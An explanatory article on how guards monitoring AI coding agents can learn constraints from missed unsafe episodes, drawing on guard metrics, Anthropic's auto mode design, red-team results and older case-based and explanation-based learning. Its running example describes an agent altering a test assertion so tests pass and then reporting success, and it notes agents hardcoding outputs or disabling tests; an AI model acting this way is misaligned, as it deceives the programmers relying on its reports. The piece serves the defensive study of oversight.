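# Learning new safety constraints from episodes that an AI system's guard missed

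## What is a missed episode, and how can a guard learn from one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, send messages or steer a robot as well as produce text. Because a wrong action can delete data or leak a secret, developers often add a guard, which is a program, a model or a set of rules that checks the agent's inputs, plans or actions and can block them. When a guard mistakenly allows something unsafe, people or software can use that example to create a new constraint, a condition under which the guard must from then on block or change an action. How far developers can rely on constraints made this way is an open question of growing practical importance.

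Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has such a guard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the guard doesn't check harmless actions such as reading a file. It also doesn't check edits to files inside the project, because a programmer can review those afterwards. A separate language model checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, and decides whether to block them based on the user's messages and the agent's actions.

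### Counting a guard's mistakes

An episode is one complete run of the guarded agent on a task, with its inputs, actions and results. Each episode is either safe or unsafe, and the guard either blocks or allows it, so there are four possible outcomes. The numbers below are invented.

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Safe episodes | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

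A miss is an unsafe episode that the guard allowed. The miss rate is the share of unsafe episodes that get through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe episodes that the guard blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Researchers often fold both kinds of mistake into one number, the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct blocks divided by that same figure plus the misses and the false alarms:

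F1 = (2 × 80) / (2 × 80 + 20 + 45) = 160 / 225 ≈ 0.71

A perfect guard scores 1, though some papers multiply the score by 100. *StepGuard* (2026), for instance, reports 83.3 on whole episodes and 84.1 on single steps for a guard built on a small language model.

F1 can fall even as a guard gets better at catching unsafe episodes. Suppose a new constraint stops 10 of the 20 misses but also blocks another 45 safe episodes. The miss rate halves, but F1 drops from 0.71 to 0.64. F1 also depends on how common unsafe episodes are. With the original miss and false-alarm rates but 9,900 safe episodes instead of 900, the guard would raise 495 false alarms and its F1 would be about 0.24. A score from a benchmark with many unsafe episodes is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, where most episodes are harmless.

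Anthropic reports the two rates separately and measures both per action. Its guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and let through 17% (nine) of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 actions in that sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

### The altered test

This example is adapted from *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2027), a study of rules learned from coding agents' failures. A programmer asks an agent to fix a function that counts the days between two dates, and tells it not to touch the tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs the function on a known input and uses a line called an assertion to compare the result with the right answer. The assertion expects 30, but the function returns 29. The agent opens the test file, changes the 30 to 29, runs the tests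 again and reports that they all pass. The bug is still there, and the agent has removed the only check that would have revealed it.

The guard allowed all this because coding agents routinely edit project files. In the design that Anthropic describes, the edit would not have reached the checking model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this behaviour "test-oracle tampering", which covers any change to anything used to decide whether code is correct: tests, assertions, expected outputs, or markers that cause a test to be skipped.

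### From the miss to a new constraint

Before this miss can help protect anyone, it has to leave a record, and someone has to notice it, confirm it, explain it and generalise from it to a new constraint. That constraint then has to pass a test against legitimate work and be deployed.

The miss occurs when the guard lets the altered assertion through. Dai and Wang work from logs that record the instruction, each action, its result and the changes to the files. Without such a log, a reviewer might find a test that expects 29, but not the instruction that forbade the change.

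Someone then has to notice the miss, which may take a while. A colleague might read through the changes, or a customer might complain about a bill that is a day short. Until then, the operator's statistics count the episode as safe and correctly allowed, which makes the guard look better than it is. The discovery probability for a given kind of miss is the chance that it is noticed and recorded, and this can be low even when people are paying attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it, while the guard blocked 89% of the same commands. These are the vendor's own figures, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code. Still, anyone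 who relies on users to report what the guard misses should expect many misses to go unreported.

A suspected miss has to be confirmed before the guard learns from it, or the guard may acquire a constraint against something harmless. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), automatic checkers flagged 31 suspected bugs in code that four coding agents had written. Dhuri read all 31, and every one was a false alarm. User reports can also be wrong. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiSA* that users disagree, blame the wrong thing, or report a preference as a safety problem. In the example, a reviewer has to check that 30 was the right answer and that the programmer had not meanwhile given permission to correct the test. Careful reviewers can agree on such judgments, as three did who independently judged 600 runs for Dai and Wang. They reached a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is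 perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A confirmed miss becomes a seed case, the starting point for a constraint.

Explaining the seed case means saying why the episode was unsafe. Dai and Wang break the explanation into the context, the action, the outcome, the supporting evidence and the stage of work at which it happened. For the altered test, the outcome is a weakened check and a bug that remains. That judgement rests on general knowledge about what tests are for, which researchers call a domain theory. If the explanation is wrong, the repair will fix the wrong thing. Anthropic found that in most of its guard's misses, the guard had correctly identified the danger but then mistaken something the user said for consent, so a longer list of dangerous commands would have done little to prevent those misses. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed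 code change, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The next step is to generalise the constraint, which decides what else it will cover. Dai and Wang's version has five fields. It applies when a task calls for a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug. It forbids changing the assertion to get past the failure, unless the task explicitly asks for the test to be corrected. The agent must instead fix the code and run the test again, and the constraint applies while it is modifying and validating the project. A rule that only forbade changing this particular 30 to 29 would be too narrow to help with later tasks, while a rule against editing tests at all would be far too broad. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), which describes a system that responds to incidents and then writes guard rules, reports both errors in rules that a language model had drafted for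 a household robot. One rule named a metal fork in a microwave and so missed other dangerous objects. Another warned that a microwave may cause a fire, which could apply to ordinary cooking.

The sixth step is to try the constraint on legitimate work. A rule against editing tests, for example, would block many useful edits. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 6,728 successful solutions by coding agents to tasks from a standard benchmark and found that 81.5% of them edited a test file. The tests that agents added caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted. Forbidding changes only to existing tests would still block many edits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers 1,259 performance fixes by agents, of which 472 changed a test file, and 44% of those 472 modified existing test cases. Some of these edits may have been shortcuts too, but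 a blanket ban would block them all. A developer who skips this step finds out from users, when the agent starts to refuse or abandon work it should have done.

A good check uses safe episodes that look like the dangerous one. Xiao and colleagues paired the fork in the microwave with a potato in the microwave, and built 50 such safe household tasks. Their incident detector, which used human-written rules, flagged none of these safe tasks. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the check part of the learning. It repairs written rules using both the unsafe episodes they missed and the safe ones they flagged, and accepts a change only if it improves the score on the whole labelled collection.

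Last, the constraint has to be put where it can take effect. Dai and Wang put their rules in the agent's instructions, so the agent can still break them. Dhuri compared a page of written rules in the project folder with a gate, a filter between the agent and a service that rejects forbidden requests. The gate stopped all 11 forbidden requests that reached it. The page served only as advice, and agents responded to it differently. When one of its rules conflicted with the task, three agents followed the task and the fourth followed the rule, which contributed to a drop in its score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. The study had too few attempted violations to show whether the page reduced them. Even a constraint that can block actions has to be in the right place. In Anthropic's design, a new rule about altered assertions would have no effect in the checking model, because edits inside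 the project never reach that model.

### Three forms in which to keep the lesson

An operator can keep the lesson as a stored case, a written rule or a retrained model. With a stored case, the guard keeps the episode largely unchanged and looks it up when a similar one occurs. A written rule states the general condition and leaves out most of the details. Retraining adds the episode to a model's training examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for agents in general, between memory held as tokens, such as pieces of text, and memory held in a model's parameters.

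Kim and colleagues compared two ways for a guard to learn from corrections: storing the corrected cases and writing general policies from them. In their simulated deployments, the guard received corrections only for its own errors. The average F1 on three benchmarks was 0.818 without learning, 0.891 with stored cases and 0.936 with policies (their F1 averages the scores for allowing and for refusing). When the researchers flipped 20% of the corrections to the wrong label, cases did slightly better than policies, scoring 0.863 against 0.857. This is because a policy drawn from a wrong label can spoil many later decisions, while a mislabelled case misleads the guard only about similar cases. The comparison leaves out retraining, which Kim and colleagues consider often impractical when reports are few and irregular.

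Reusing a stored verdict is unreliable when actions that look the same can be harmless or harmful depending on their purpose. Changing a 30 to a 29 in the altered test is one such action, since the edit is identical whether the test or the function was wrong. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) found that, for actions of this kind, reusing the verdict on the most similar past action was only about 58% accurate. Having a language model judge each action afresh with past cases as context, and admitting only cases on which two models agreed, raised accuracy from 70% to 84%, though in replays of prepared examples rather than live use. In Yang's tests, fixed rules did well when the danger lay in a recognisable string of text but made no progress when it lay in intent.

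Written rules are appealing because people can read and correct them. For example, one rule in *AutoSpec* blocks destructive file commands unless the target is a temporary file, and anyone can see what it does and argue about the exception. Ma and colleagues contrast this with trained classifiers, which don't show why they flagged something. But their rules are built from only 16 to 24 ready-made conditions for each field of use, so they can't cover a danger that none of those conditions describes.

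### What the new constraint should stop

At a minimum, the guard should block a missed episode if it happens again. Xiao and colleagues ran a coding agent on 100 risky tasks and counted 54 incidents. They reran the tasks with guard rules written after the first run and counted 6. After further repairs, a third run produced none. Nine rules were enough, so each must have covered several incidents. But because the rules came from the same tasks, the experiment mainly shows that the guard no longer repeats its earlier failures.

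Blocking other episodes of the same kind is harder. In a different project, an agent might delete the assertion, mark the test to be skipped, or overwrite a file of expected results. Testing whether a guard can block these variations requires new cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the guard in Claude Code. After Anthropic strengthened the guard, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened guard caught about half of the attacks that the old one would have missed, and let through about 2% of those the old one would have caught. The improvement generalised to new attacks, though these came from the same testers. Anthropic gives no figure from this exercise for how much legitimate work the strengthened guard blocked that the old one would have allowed.

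Other kinds of failure lie beyond that. Suppose the agent leaves the tests alone but writes a function that returns 30 for the one pair of dates in the test and 29 for every similar pair. A rule about altering tests does not apply. A broader rule, such as "do not make a check pass without doing the work it checks", would cover both cases, but it is vaguer and more likely to flag honest work. Xiao and colleagues found that one rule typically covers a cluster of similar tasks and that a different pattern of risk usually needs its own rule.

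Operators seldom meet exactly the same episode twice, so a guard needs to learn more than how to stop repeats. Learning from misses is reliable to the extent that the new constraints stop further failures of the same kind, and failures of other kinds, without blocking too much legitimate work. How much is too much depends partly on what happens after a block. At Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4%, a task of 250 ordinary actions would have one false alarm on average. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. If every false alarm ended the session, the same rate would be a serious problem for long tasks.

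## What have case-based systems shown about learning from failed expectations?

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers built programs that learned from their own mistakes. The programs planned recipes and delivery routes, played chess, and read short stories, all in small simulated worlds. The designers could trace every step from a mistake to what the program learned from it, so they found out a good deal about where such learning fails.

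### Memory organised around failure

Many of these programs grew out of the work of Roger Schank, a cognitive scientist at Yale. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) retraces how his theory developed. The theory began with scripts, which are stored sequences of the usual events in a familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal. A script supplies expectations about what comes next, so a reader doesn't have to reason out every link in a story. But each script stood alone, so a program with one script for doctors and another for dentists would learn nothing about dentists when a doctor refused a credit card, whereas a person would expect a dentist to refuse it too.

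Schank's theory of dynamic memory (1982) builds event sequences from smaller scenes that several sequences can share. Visits to doctors and dentists use the same scene for paying, so a lesson stored in that scene applies to both. According to the theory, when an event contradicts an expectation, the person looks for an explanation and files the episode with the knowledge that produced the wrong prediction. A later failure of the same kind brings the earlier one to mind, and comparing the two may show what went wrong in both.

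ALFRED, a Yale program that read arguments about economics, worked this way. It accepted an argument that the government should control credit cards to fight inflation, because the cards accounted for $55 billion of credit, which was a lot by its everyday rule. Then it read that total credit was $1.23 trillion, and it stored the episode as an exception to the rule. Later it read that a small petrol tax would cut consumption by 100,000 gallons a day. That seemed too large an effect for a small tax, and the failed expectation led ALFRED to retrieve the credit card episode. In both cases the amount was a small part of the total, since drivers were using more than 6 million gallons a day. Schank and Leake suggest that the comparison could yield a better rule, which is to judge an amount only when there is something to compare it with.

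An earlier program, IPP, could not explain what it read. It generalised from whatever features recurred in newspaper reports of terrorism. After reading about two bombings in India that each killed two people, it concluded that bombings in India always kill two. It could also detect that an event was unusual, as when Iraqi officials in Paris shot a gunman who had already surrendered, but it could do nothing more with that information. Schank and Leake argue that the causes of an event should determine which of its details matter. The time of day is probably irrelevant when a car breaks down, but it may explain a crash at 2 a.m. if that is when the bars close.

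### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

In *Failure-driven Memory*, Schank (1999) treats the ability to find the most similar past experience as the basis of learning. Case-based reasoning turns this idea into a method that researchers usually describe as a four-step cycle. The program retrieves the stored case most like the new problem, reuses its solution with any necessary changes, revises the solution if it proves wrong, and retains the result as a new case.

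*Case-based Planning* (Hammond, 1986) describes CHEF, the best-known program of this kind, which creates Szechwan recipes. Given a request for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF retrieved a recipe for beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. It then ran the new recipe in a simulator, a set of rules for what each cooking step does to the ingredients. When CHEF compared the simulated dish with its goals, it found that the broccoli was soggy instead of crisp.

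CHEF traced the result back through the simulator's rules to find the cause. The broccoli had gone soggy because it cooked in water that the beef gave off as it fried. In general terms, one step had a side effect that spoiled another step happening at the same time. CHEF had a set of repair strategies for each general pattern like this. One strategy was to add a step that would deal with the liquid, but CHEF found no such step. Another was to split the step in two, so CHEF rewrote the recipe to fry the beef and the broccoli separately and combine them afterwards.

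CHEF then filed the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problem it avoided. It filed the failure under the features that predicted it, which were meat, a crisp vegetable and stir-frying. A later request for chicken with snow peas matched those features, although the two dishes have no main ingredient in common. CHEF could therefore predict soggy vegetables before cooking, and it started from the repaired beef recipe because that recipe already avoided the problem.

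ALFRED recalled an old failure only after a new one had occurred, whereas CHEF recalled it in time to prevent the new one, which is what an operator wants from a guard. Hammond reasoned that every plan tests the planner's knowledge of the world, so a failed plan shows that the knowledge needs repair as well as the plan. If CHEF had corrected only the beef recipe, it would still have ruined the snow peas.

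### A stored case that nobody can find

A program can store the right lesson and still not benefit from it. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) gives an example from Meta-AQUA, a program that tried to explain events in simple computer-generated stories. In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. The program's only explanation for barking was that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so its first explanation was that the vase had threatened the dog. The story then revealed that the dog had smelled marijuana. Meta-AQUA stored this new explanation under "dog barks at a container".

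In a later story, the dog barks at a rug with marijuana underneath. A rug isn't a container, so Meta-AQUA didn't retrieve the explanation it needed and could offer none. Once the story had supplied the answer, the program generalised it and found the old copy while storing it as a new explanation. It merged the two and filed the result under "dog barks at a possible hiding place", a category that includes both vases and rugs. The new label captured why the dog barked, rather than describing the object as the first label had.

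CHEF learned from a strawberry soufflé that didn't rise because the fruit added too much liquid. It marked the combination of fruit and soufflé as a warning sign, and also the combination of liquid and soufflé, so that it would predict the same problem with other wet ingredients.

The operator of a guard faces the same question of where to file the altered test. If the operator stores it under "agent edits an assertion", the guard won't retrieve it when another agent overwrites a file of expected results. "Agent weakens a check on its own work" would cover both, but it is harder to recognise in a stream of commands. The operator has to index the case by its cause, but the guard must be able to detect that cause before the damage is done. Yang's poor results from reusing past verdicts when the danger lay in intent show that systems using language models still have this difficulty.

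### Learning from bad retrievals

A program may also retrieve a case that seems to fit a new problem but doesn't. *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations Through Explanation-Based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* (Ihrig and Kambhampati, 1997) presents a planner, DERSNLP+EBL, that learns from each such mistake. The planner stores the sequence of decisions that solved an earlier problem, replays those decisions on a new problem, and then tries to extend the result to cover whatever is new.

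Suppose that in an old case, a plane collects one package and takes it to an airport. A new problem adds a second package for the same destination. If that package is along the old route, the plane can pick it up on the way. If it is off the route, and the plane may not visit any airport twice, no extension of the old plan will work. The planner detects this retrieval error when every extension fails and it has to undo some of the decisions it replayed.

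Each dead end in the search contains a contradiction, such as two steps that must each come before the other. The planner works back through its decisions until it can state the conflict in terms of the original problem. In the example, the old case fails when an extra package for the same destination is not already there, on the plane or on the plane's route. The planner attaches this reason to the old case and stores the new solution beneath it. Before reusing the old case, it checks whether the reason applies and, if so, uses the new solution instead.

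Ihrig and Kambhampati compared this method with retrieval by a fixed measure of similarity and with planning from scratch. The table gives the total computing time in seconds for 30 delivery problems of each size. Each goal is one package to deliver.

| Goals per problem | Learned retrieval | Fixed similarity | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 34 | 56 |
| 3 | 146 | 290 | 402 |
| 4 | 32 | 916 | 2,967 |

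On problems with four goals, learned retrieval was almost 30 times as fast as fixed similarity, and the planner never had to undo a replayed case. However, the researchers included only problems whose retrieved case had already failed once. The experiment therefore shows how much learning from a failure helps when that failure recurs, but not how often failures recur. In a second set of problems, from an artificial domain, fixed similarity was slower than using no memory. On the largest of these problems, it took 41 seconds, compared with 21 seconds without memory and 3 seconds with learned retrieval.

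A later test used randomly generated problems without that selection. Planning from scratch, the planner solved none of the six-goal problems within 500 seconds each. It solved half of the six-goal problems after training on 20 other problems, and 93% after training on 80. Training on another 40 did not raise that share. This is stronger evidence that the whole method works. However, the test had no fixed-similarity version for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about bad retrievals and how much from having a library of cases.

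DERSNLP+EBL also has advantages that an operator lacks. It starts with complete knowledge of what each action does, and it can detect a bad retrieval without anyone reporting it, because a bad retrieval forces the planner to backtrack.

### Which part was at fault?

A system might fail because it filed its knowledge badly, because the knowledge itself was wrong, or because it never applied the knowledge. Researchers call the task of deciding between such causes blame assignment.

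Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues studied learning from failed expectations with a chess program in *Plan Debugging in an Intentional System* (1991). To save computation, the program didn't search the whole board for threats after each move. Its threat rules described what a threat looks like, and its focus rules determined where on the board to apply them. In one game, the opponent advanced a pawn, which opened a line from a bishop to the program's rook. The threat rules covered diagonal captures by bishops, but the focus rules applied them only to the piece that had just moved. The program therefore missed the threat, took a pawn with its knight and lost the rook.

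The program had a model of itself that recorded the assumptions behind each decision. It had ranked taking the pawn above blocking any threat. That ranking assumed that it had detected every threat, which in turn assumed that its threat rules and focus rules were adequate. To find out which had failed, the program applied all its threat rules to the whole board. They detected the bishop's attack, so the fault was in the focus rules. The program then learned a new focus rule, and Collins and colleagues report that it no longer missed such attacks, whichever pieces were involved. Their advice, "when a plan fails, debug the planner, not just the plan," is sound, although they describe only this one case and give no statistics.

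An operator could run much the same experiment on the altered test by giving the edit and the programmer's instruction directly to the model that checks actions. If the model blocks the edit, the fault lies in the rule that lets edits inside the project skip the check. If the model allows it, sending more edits for checking won't help. The two results require different repairs, and the operator can't tell which is needed from the missed episode alone.

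Susan Fox's planner ROBBIE (Re-Organization of Behavior By Introspective Evaluation) looked for faults in its own reasoning more systematically. It planned routes through the streets of a simulated town. *Introspective Learning for Case-Based Planning* (Fox, 1995) describes how the program used a model of how its reasoning ought to go, written as a list of assertions. One assertion was that no case in memory would turn out to be more similar to the problem than the case ROBBIE had retrieved. When its reasoning broke an assertion, ROBBIE looked for related failures and then repaired the fault, usually by adding a feature that it should have used to file and find its cases. Fox compares this to a driver who knows that one-way streets exist, forgets to consider them when planning a route, and resolves to check for them next time.

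ROBBIE generally reached its destinations more often when it could both store new cases and refine its index than when it could only store cases. In one anomalous sequence of problems, however, the two versions had similar success rates, and the version that only stored cases had the best runs.

After a system finds a fault, it still has to decide what to do about it, which is harder when there are several. In the story of the vase, Meta-AQUA had to correct both its belief that dogs bark only at living things and its choice of explanation. If it filed the new explanation before correcting the belief, the filing would depend on an outdated definition. Cox and Ram therefore had the program turn its diagnosis into explicit learning goals and plan the order of the repairs.

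Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on 166 stories in six runs. The program earned one point for asking a question about a puzzling event, another for giving any answer and a third for a correct answer. It averaged 94 points per run with learning goals, 76 when it applied its repairs in random order and 47 without learning. In the one run that Cox and Ram report story by story, it gave 25 correct answers with learning goals and 7 with random order, even though the random version had tried to learn more than three times as often. They warn that badly ordered learning can be worse than none, but their evidence is weak. It consists of a one-point difference on a single story, and random-order learning beat no learning in all six runs. Meta-AQUA also had no working step for checking whether a lesson was correct.

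### No prediction, no failure

All of these programs need a prediction and a way to check it. Freed and Collins (1993), in *A Model-based Approach to Learning from Attention-focusing Failures*, write that the learner relies on "the observed failure of specific, monitored expectations". CHEF had a simulator and a list of goals to check the dish against. The chess program lost a rook, and Meta-AQUA's stories eventually included the right explanation. Cox and Ram classify the possibilities by whether the program made a prediction and whether it observed an outcome.

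| | Outcome observed | No outcome observed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction made** | Contradiction, or unexpected success | False expectation: the predicted event never comes |
| **No prediction made** | Impasse (the program tried to predict and couldn't), or surprise (it should have tried) | Nothing to learn from |

When the agent in the altered-test episode changes the 30 to a 29, the guard has no prediction about test files and nobody has yet observed that the bug is still there, so the episode belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. Even if the operator monitored the expectation that all the tests pass when the agent finishes, it wouldn't help, because the agent's change makes the altered test pass.

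Weeks later, a customer complains about a bill that is a day short. This outcome makes the episode a surprise in Cox and Ram's sense, because it shows that the guard should have made a prediction and didn't. Explanation, blame assignment and filing can now begin if someone connects the bill to the edit. If the customer never notices the error, even a perfect version of CHEF's method would have no observed failure to learn from.

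ROBBIE's design suggests a partial remedy, which is to monitor how the work is done as well as how it turns out. An operator could have predicted that fixing this bug would change the function but not the assertion, and the log would have shown immediately that the prediction was wrong. But someone has to think of the right prediction before the miss. A general expectation that agents won't change test files would fail on most successful tasks, judging by Goel and colleagues' results.

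Checking more predictions also takes more effort. Freed and Collins describe a passenger on the Tokyo subway who misses a stop while reading a novel. The passenger would have caught the announcement by listening closely to every sound on the train, but could not have read the novel. Similarly, an operator who has a model check every edit against a prediction will catch more altered tests, but will also run many checks on harmless edits.

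## Can explaining a single miss justify a general constraint?

Once someone has traced the customer's short bill to the altered assertion, the operator has one confirmed miss and wants a constraint that also covers episodes nobody has seen yet. One example is usually far too little to generalise from, but in the 1980s researchers developed explanation-based learning, which lets a program do so if it already has a lot of knowledge about its subject. The program works out why its one example turned out as it did, then drops every detail that the explanation doesn't need.

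*Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) illustrates the idea with hearts, a card game in which players avoid winning tricks that contain hearts. A student watches a teacher who has to follow an eight of hearts and holds the queen, seven, four and two. The teacher plays the seven. The student reasons that the seven is sure to lose the trick, and that getting rid of a high card is better than getting rid of a low one because high cards may win unwanted tricks later. This reasoning doesn't depend on the score or on how many tricks the players have finished, so the student can ignore those details and form a general rule: whenever a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card certain to lose.

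### Four inputs and two steps

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, turned this idea into a precise procedure. It needs four inputs:

- a target concept, which is what the program should learn to recognise
- a training example of that concept
- a domain theory, written out as facts and general rules
- an operationality criterion, which sets the terms that the finished rule may use, so that someone can apply it.

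Without an operationality criterion there would be nothing to learn, because the definition of the target concept would already be a correct answer.

One example is about stacking objects. Under the target concept, it is safe to put x on y if y isn't fragile or x is lighter than y. The training example is a box on an end table. In the domain theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 units by default. The finished rule may use only features that are easy to observe, such as volume, density and the type of object.

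The program begins by proving that the example fits the concept. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the stack is safe. The proof doesn't use the objects' colours or their owners' names.

The program then works backwards through the proof to find what each step requires in general. This gives the rule that x is safe to stack on y whenever y is an end table and volume(x) × density(x) < 5. The condition comes directly from the proof, whereas a program that looked for features common to many safe stacks would have had to try a vast number of simpler conditions before it reached the product of two measurements.

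### A proof for the altered test

To apply the procedure to the altered test, we use "unsafe change" as the target concept. A change is unsafe if it spoils the evidence about the agent's own work without authority from the task. The domain theory below is invented, and a real one would be much larger. The letter c stands for anything in the project that an agent might change, and w stands for a piece of code.

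| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agent changes c, c is a check, c judges w, and w is the agent's own work | the change spoils the evidence about that work |
| 2 | the task asks the agent to fix w | w is the agent's own work |
| 3 | c affects the result of a test that runs w | c judges w |
| 4 | c is an assertion, a file of expected results or a marker that skips a test | c is a check |
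| 5 | the task asks for a change to c | the task authorises the change |

If nothing in the theory shows that the task authorises a change, the guard assumes that it doesn't.

The line that expects 30 is an assertion, so it is a check (rule 4). It affects the result of a test that runs the date function, so it judges that function (rule 3). The programmer asked the agent to fix the function, which makes the function the agent's own work (rule 2). The agent therefore spoiled the evidence about its own work by changing the assertion (rule 1). The task didn't ask for that change, so rule 5 doesn't apply and the change was unsafe.

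This proof never mentions dates, the numbers 30 and 29, or the customer's bill, so the general rule can leave them out. But some things do have to match. The code that the test runs must be the code that the agent is fixing, and any permission must concern the same check that the agent changes. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the general rule is:

changes(agent, c) ∧ check(c) ∧ affects-test-of(c, w) ∧ asked-to-fix(agent, w) ∧ ¬asks-to-change(task, c) → unsafe

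Under this rule, an agent may not change any check on its own work unless the task authorises the change. The rule came from one edit to one number, but it also stops an agent from overwriting a file of expected results in a project unrelated to dates.

How far the rule reaches depends partly on the operationality criterion. If the guard can quickly look up the list in rule 4, the word "check" can stay in the rule. If the rule may refer only to the text of the edited line, the proof has to go down to the assertion, and the rule will cover only assertions. Mitchell and colleagues note that the rule's reach also depends on how general the domain theory's rules are. Suppose the theory treated a change as unauthorised only when the programmer had forbidden it. The altered test would still count as unsafe, because the programmer had told the agent not to touch the tests, but the new constraint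 would apply only after an explicit ban.

A program that learns from surface similarity would compare the altered test with other misses and keep whatever they had in common. If three misses all happened to involve an agent lowering a number in a Python test file, the program might learn to block exactly that. The constraint would let an agent delete the assertion but stop it from lowering a number that really was too high. IPP's conclusion about bombings in India was the same kind of mistake.

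### What the proof guarantees

A single example can be enough because the new constraint follows logically from the domain theory, so it is correct if the theory is correct. In principle, the program could derive every consequence of the theory in advance, without any example. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program that worked out every possible design for a cup would waste most of its computation on cups that nobody will ever see. From a miss, the operator learns which consequence of the theory is worth deriving next.

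The drawback of this guarantee is that the guard learns nothing that wasn't already implicit in the theory. Working out what the theory implies can still teach it a lot. The rules of chess determine the best strategy, yet nobody who has just learned them can play well. But if the theory contains nothing about a certain danger, the guard can't learn about that danger from the proof. The constraint also covers only cases with the same explanation. For example, it wouldn't stop an agent from writing a function that works only for the tested dates, because that doesn't change any check.

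In practice, the rules are often even narrower than the theory allows. *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* (Etzioni and Minton, 1992) found that explanation-based learning frequently keeps irrelevant features of its training examples.

A proof that a change was unsafe also doesn't show that blocking it is the best response. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) describes a similar gap in LEX2, a program that learned how to solve integrals. LEX2 solved ∫5x² dx by moving the 5 outside the integral, and its proof showed that the same move works for other constants and almost all other powers of x. It then adopted the move as the best one for all such problems, but for ∫0x⁴ dx it is better to multiply out the zero. Similarly, when an agent tries to change an assertion, the guard might do better to ask the programmer than to block the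 change, and the five rules don't establish which is better.

### Two gaps in the theory

If the operator had forgotten rule 5, the proof for the altered test would still succeed, but no change could count as authorised. When a programmer found that a test was wrong and asked the agent to correct it, the guard would block the correction.

Now suppose rule 5 is in place and an agent edits the build settings, which in many projects determine which tests run. The agent removes the failing test from the list, and the remaining tests pass. Rule 4 doesn't cover build settings, so the guard can't prove that they are a check, and it allows the change.

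One gap makes the constraint too broad and the other makes it too narrow, but in both cases the guard gives the right verdict on the altered test. Testing a new constraint on the case it came from would therefore not reveal either fault.

*The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (Rajamoney and DeJong, 1987) extended an earlier classification by Mitchell and colleagues and described the signs of each kind of fault. The examples in the right-hand column apply the extended classification to the altered test.

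| Fault in the theory | Symptom | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | The program can't complete an explanation | Rule 4 omits build settings |
| The rules lack detail | Several explanations fit and the program can't choose | The theory can't distinguish an agent that overlooked an instruction from one that ignored it |
| A rule is wrong | The program reaches contradictory conclusions | A rule says that code is correct whenever its tests pass |
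| An exception is missing | The program reaches contradictory conclusions | Rule 5 is missing |
| The theory is too detailed to use | The program runs out of time or memory | The theory describes every instruction that the processor carries out |

An operator will see some of these symptoms much sooner than others. If the exception is missing, the first programmer whose correction the guard blocks will probably complain. If build settings are missing, no one will see that the explanation is incomplete until someone has noticed the disabled test and tried to say why disabling it was unsafe.

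Rajamoney and DeJong proposed repairing theories by experiment. In their example, someone heats a mixture of alcohol and water, and a liquid collects in a second container. The theory doesn't specify which of the two boils first, so the program can explain the liquid as alcohol, water or a mixture. It then designs an experiment to find out which. Their paper reports no measurements of how well this works, but the approach suits the altered test, because the operator can count the days between the two dates by hand to find out whether the function or the assertion was wrong.

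### Repairing the theory from further cases

When a theory is too narrow, the rules derived from it miss cases they should cover. *Detecting and Correcting Errors of Omission After Explanation-Based Learning* (Pazzani, 1989) describes a technique that detects such an error, traces it to one rule in the domain theory and revises that rule. For the disabled test, this means adding build settings to rule 4 rather than writing a separate constraint about them. The correction then carries over to every other constraint that depends on rule 4. *Integrated Learning with Incorrect and Incomplete Theories* (Pazzani, 1988) reports that Pazzani's program OCCAM could also learn a new rule from data to complete an explanation, and could revise what it had learned when the theory behind it proved wrong.

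Hall (1988), in *Learning by Failing to Explain*, uses an incomplete explanation to locate the gap in a program's knowledge. Suppose a program that knows how to build adders, the circuits that add numbers, is given one with an unfamiliar part. It can explain everything except that part, which sits where an exclusive-or gate should be, so it guesses that the part is another way to build that gate. In the case of the disabled test, the theory can establish that the agent was working on the function, that the setting affected a test of the function and that nobody had authorised the change. The explanation lacks only the claim that a build setting is a check, so that becomes the guess. Hall's method doesn't verify its guesses, so a person would still have to decide whether this one is true.

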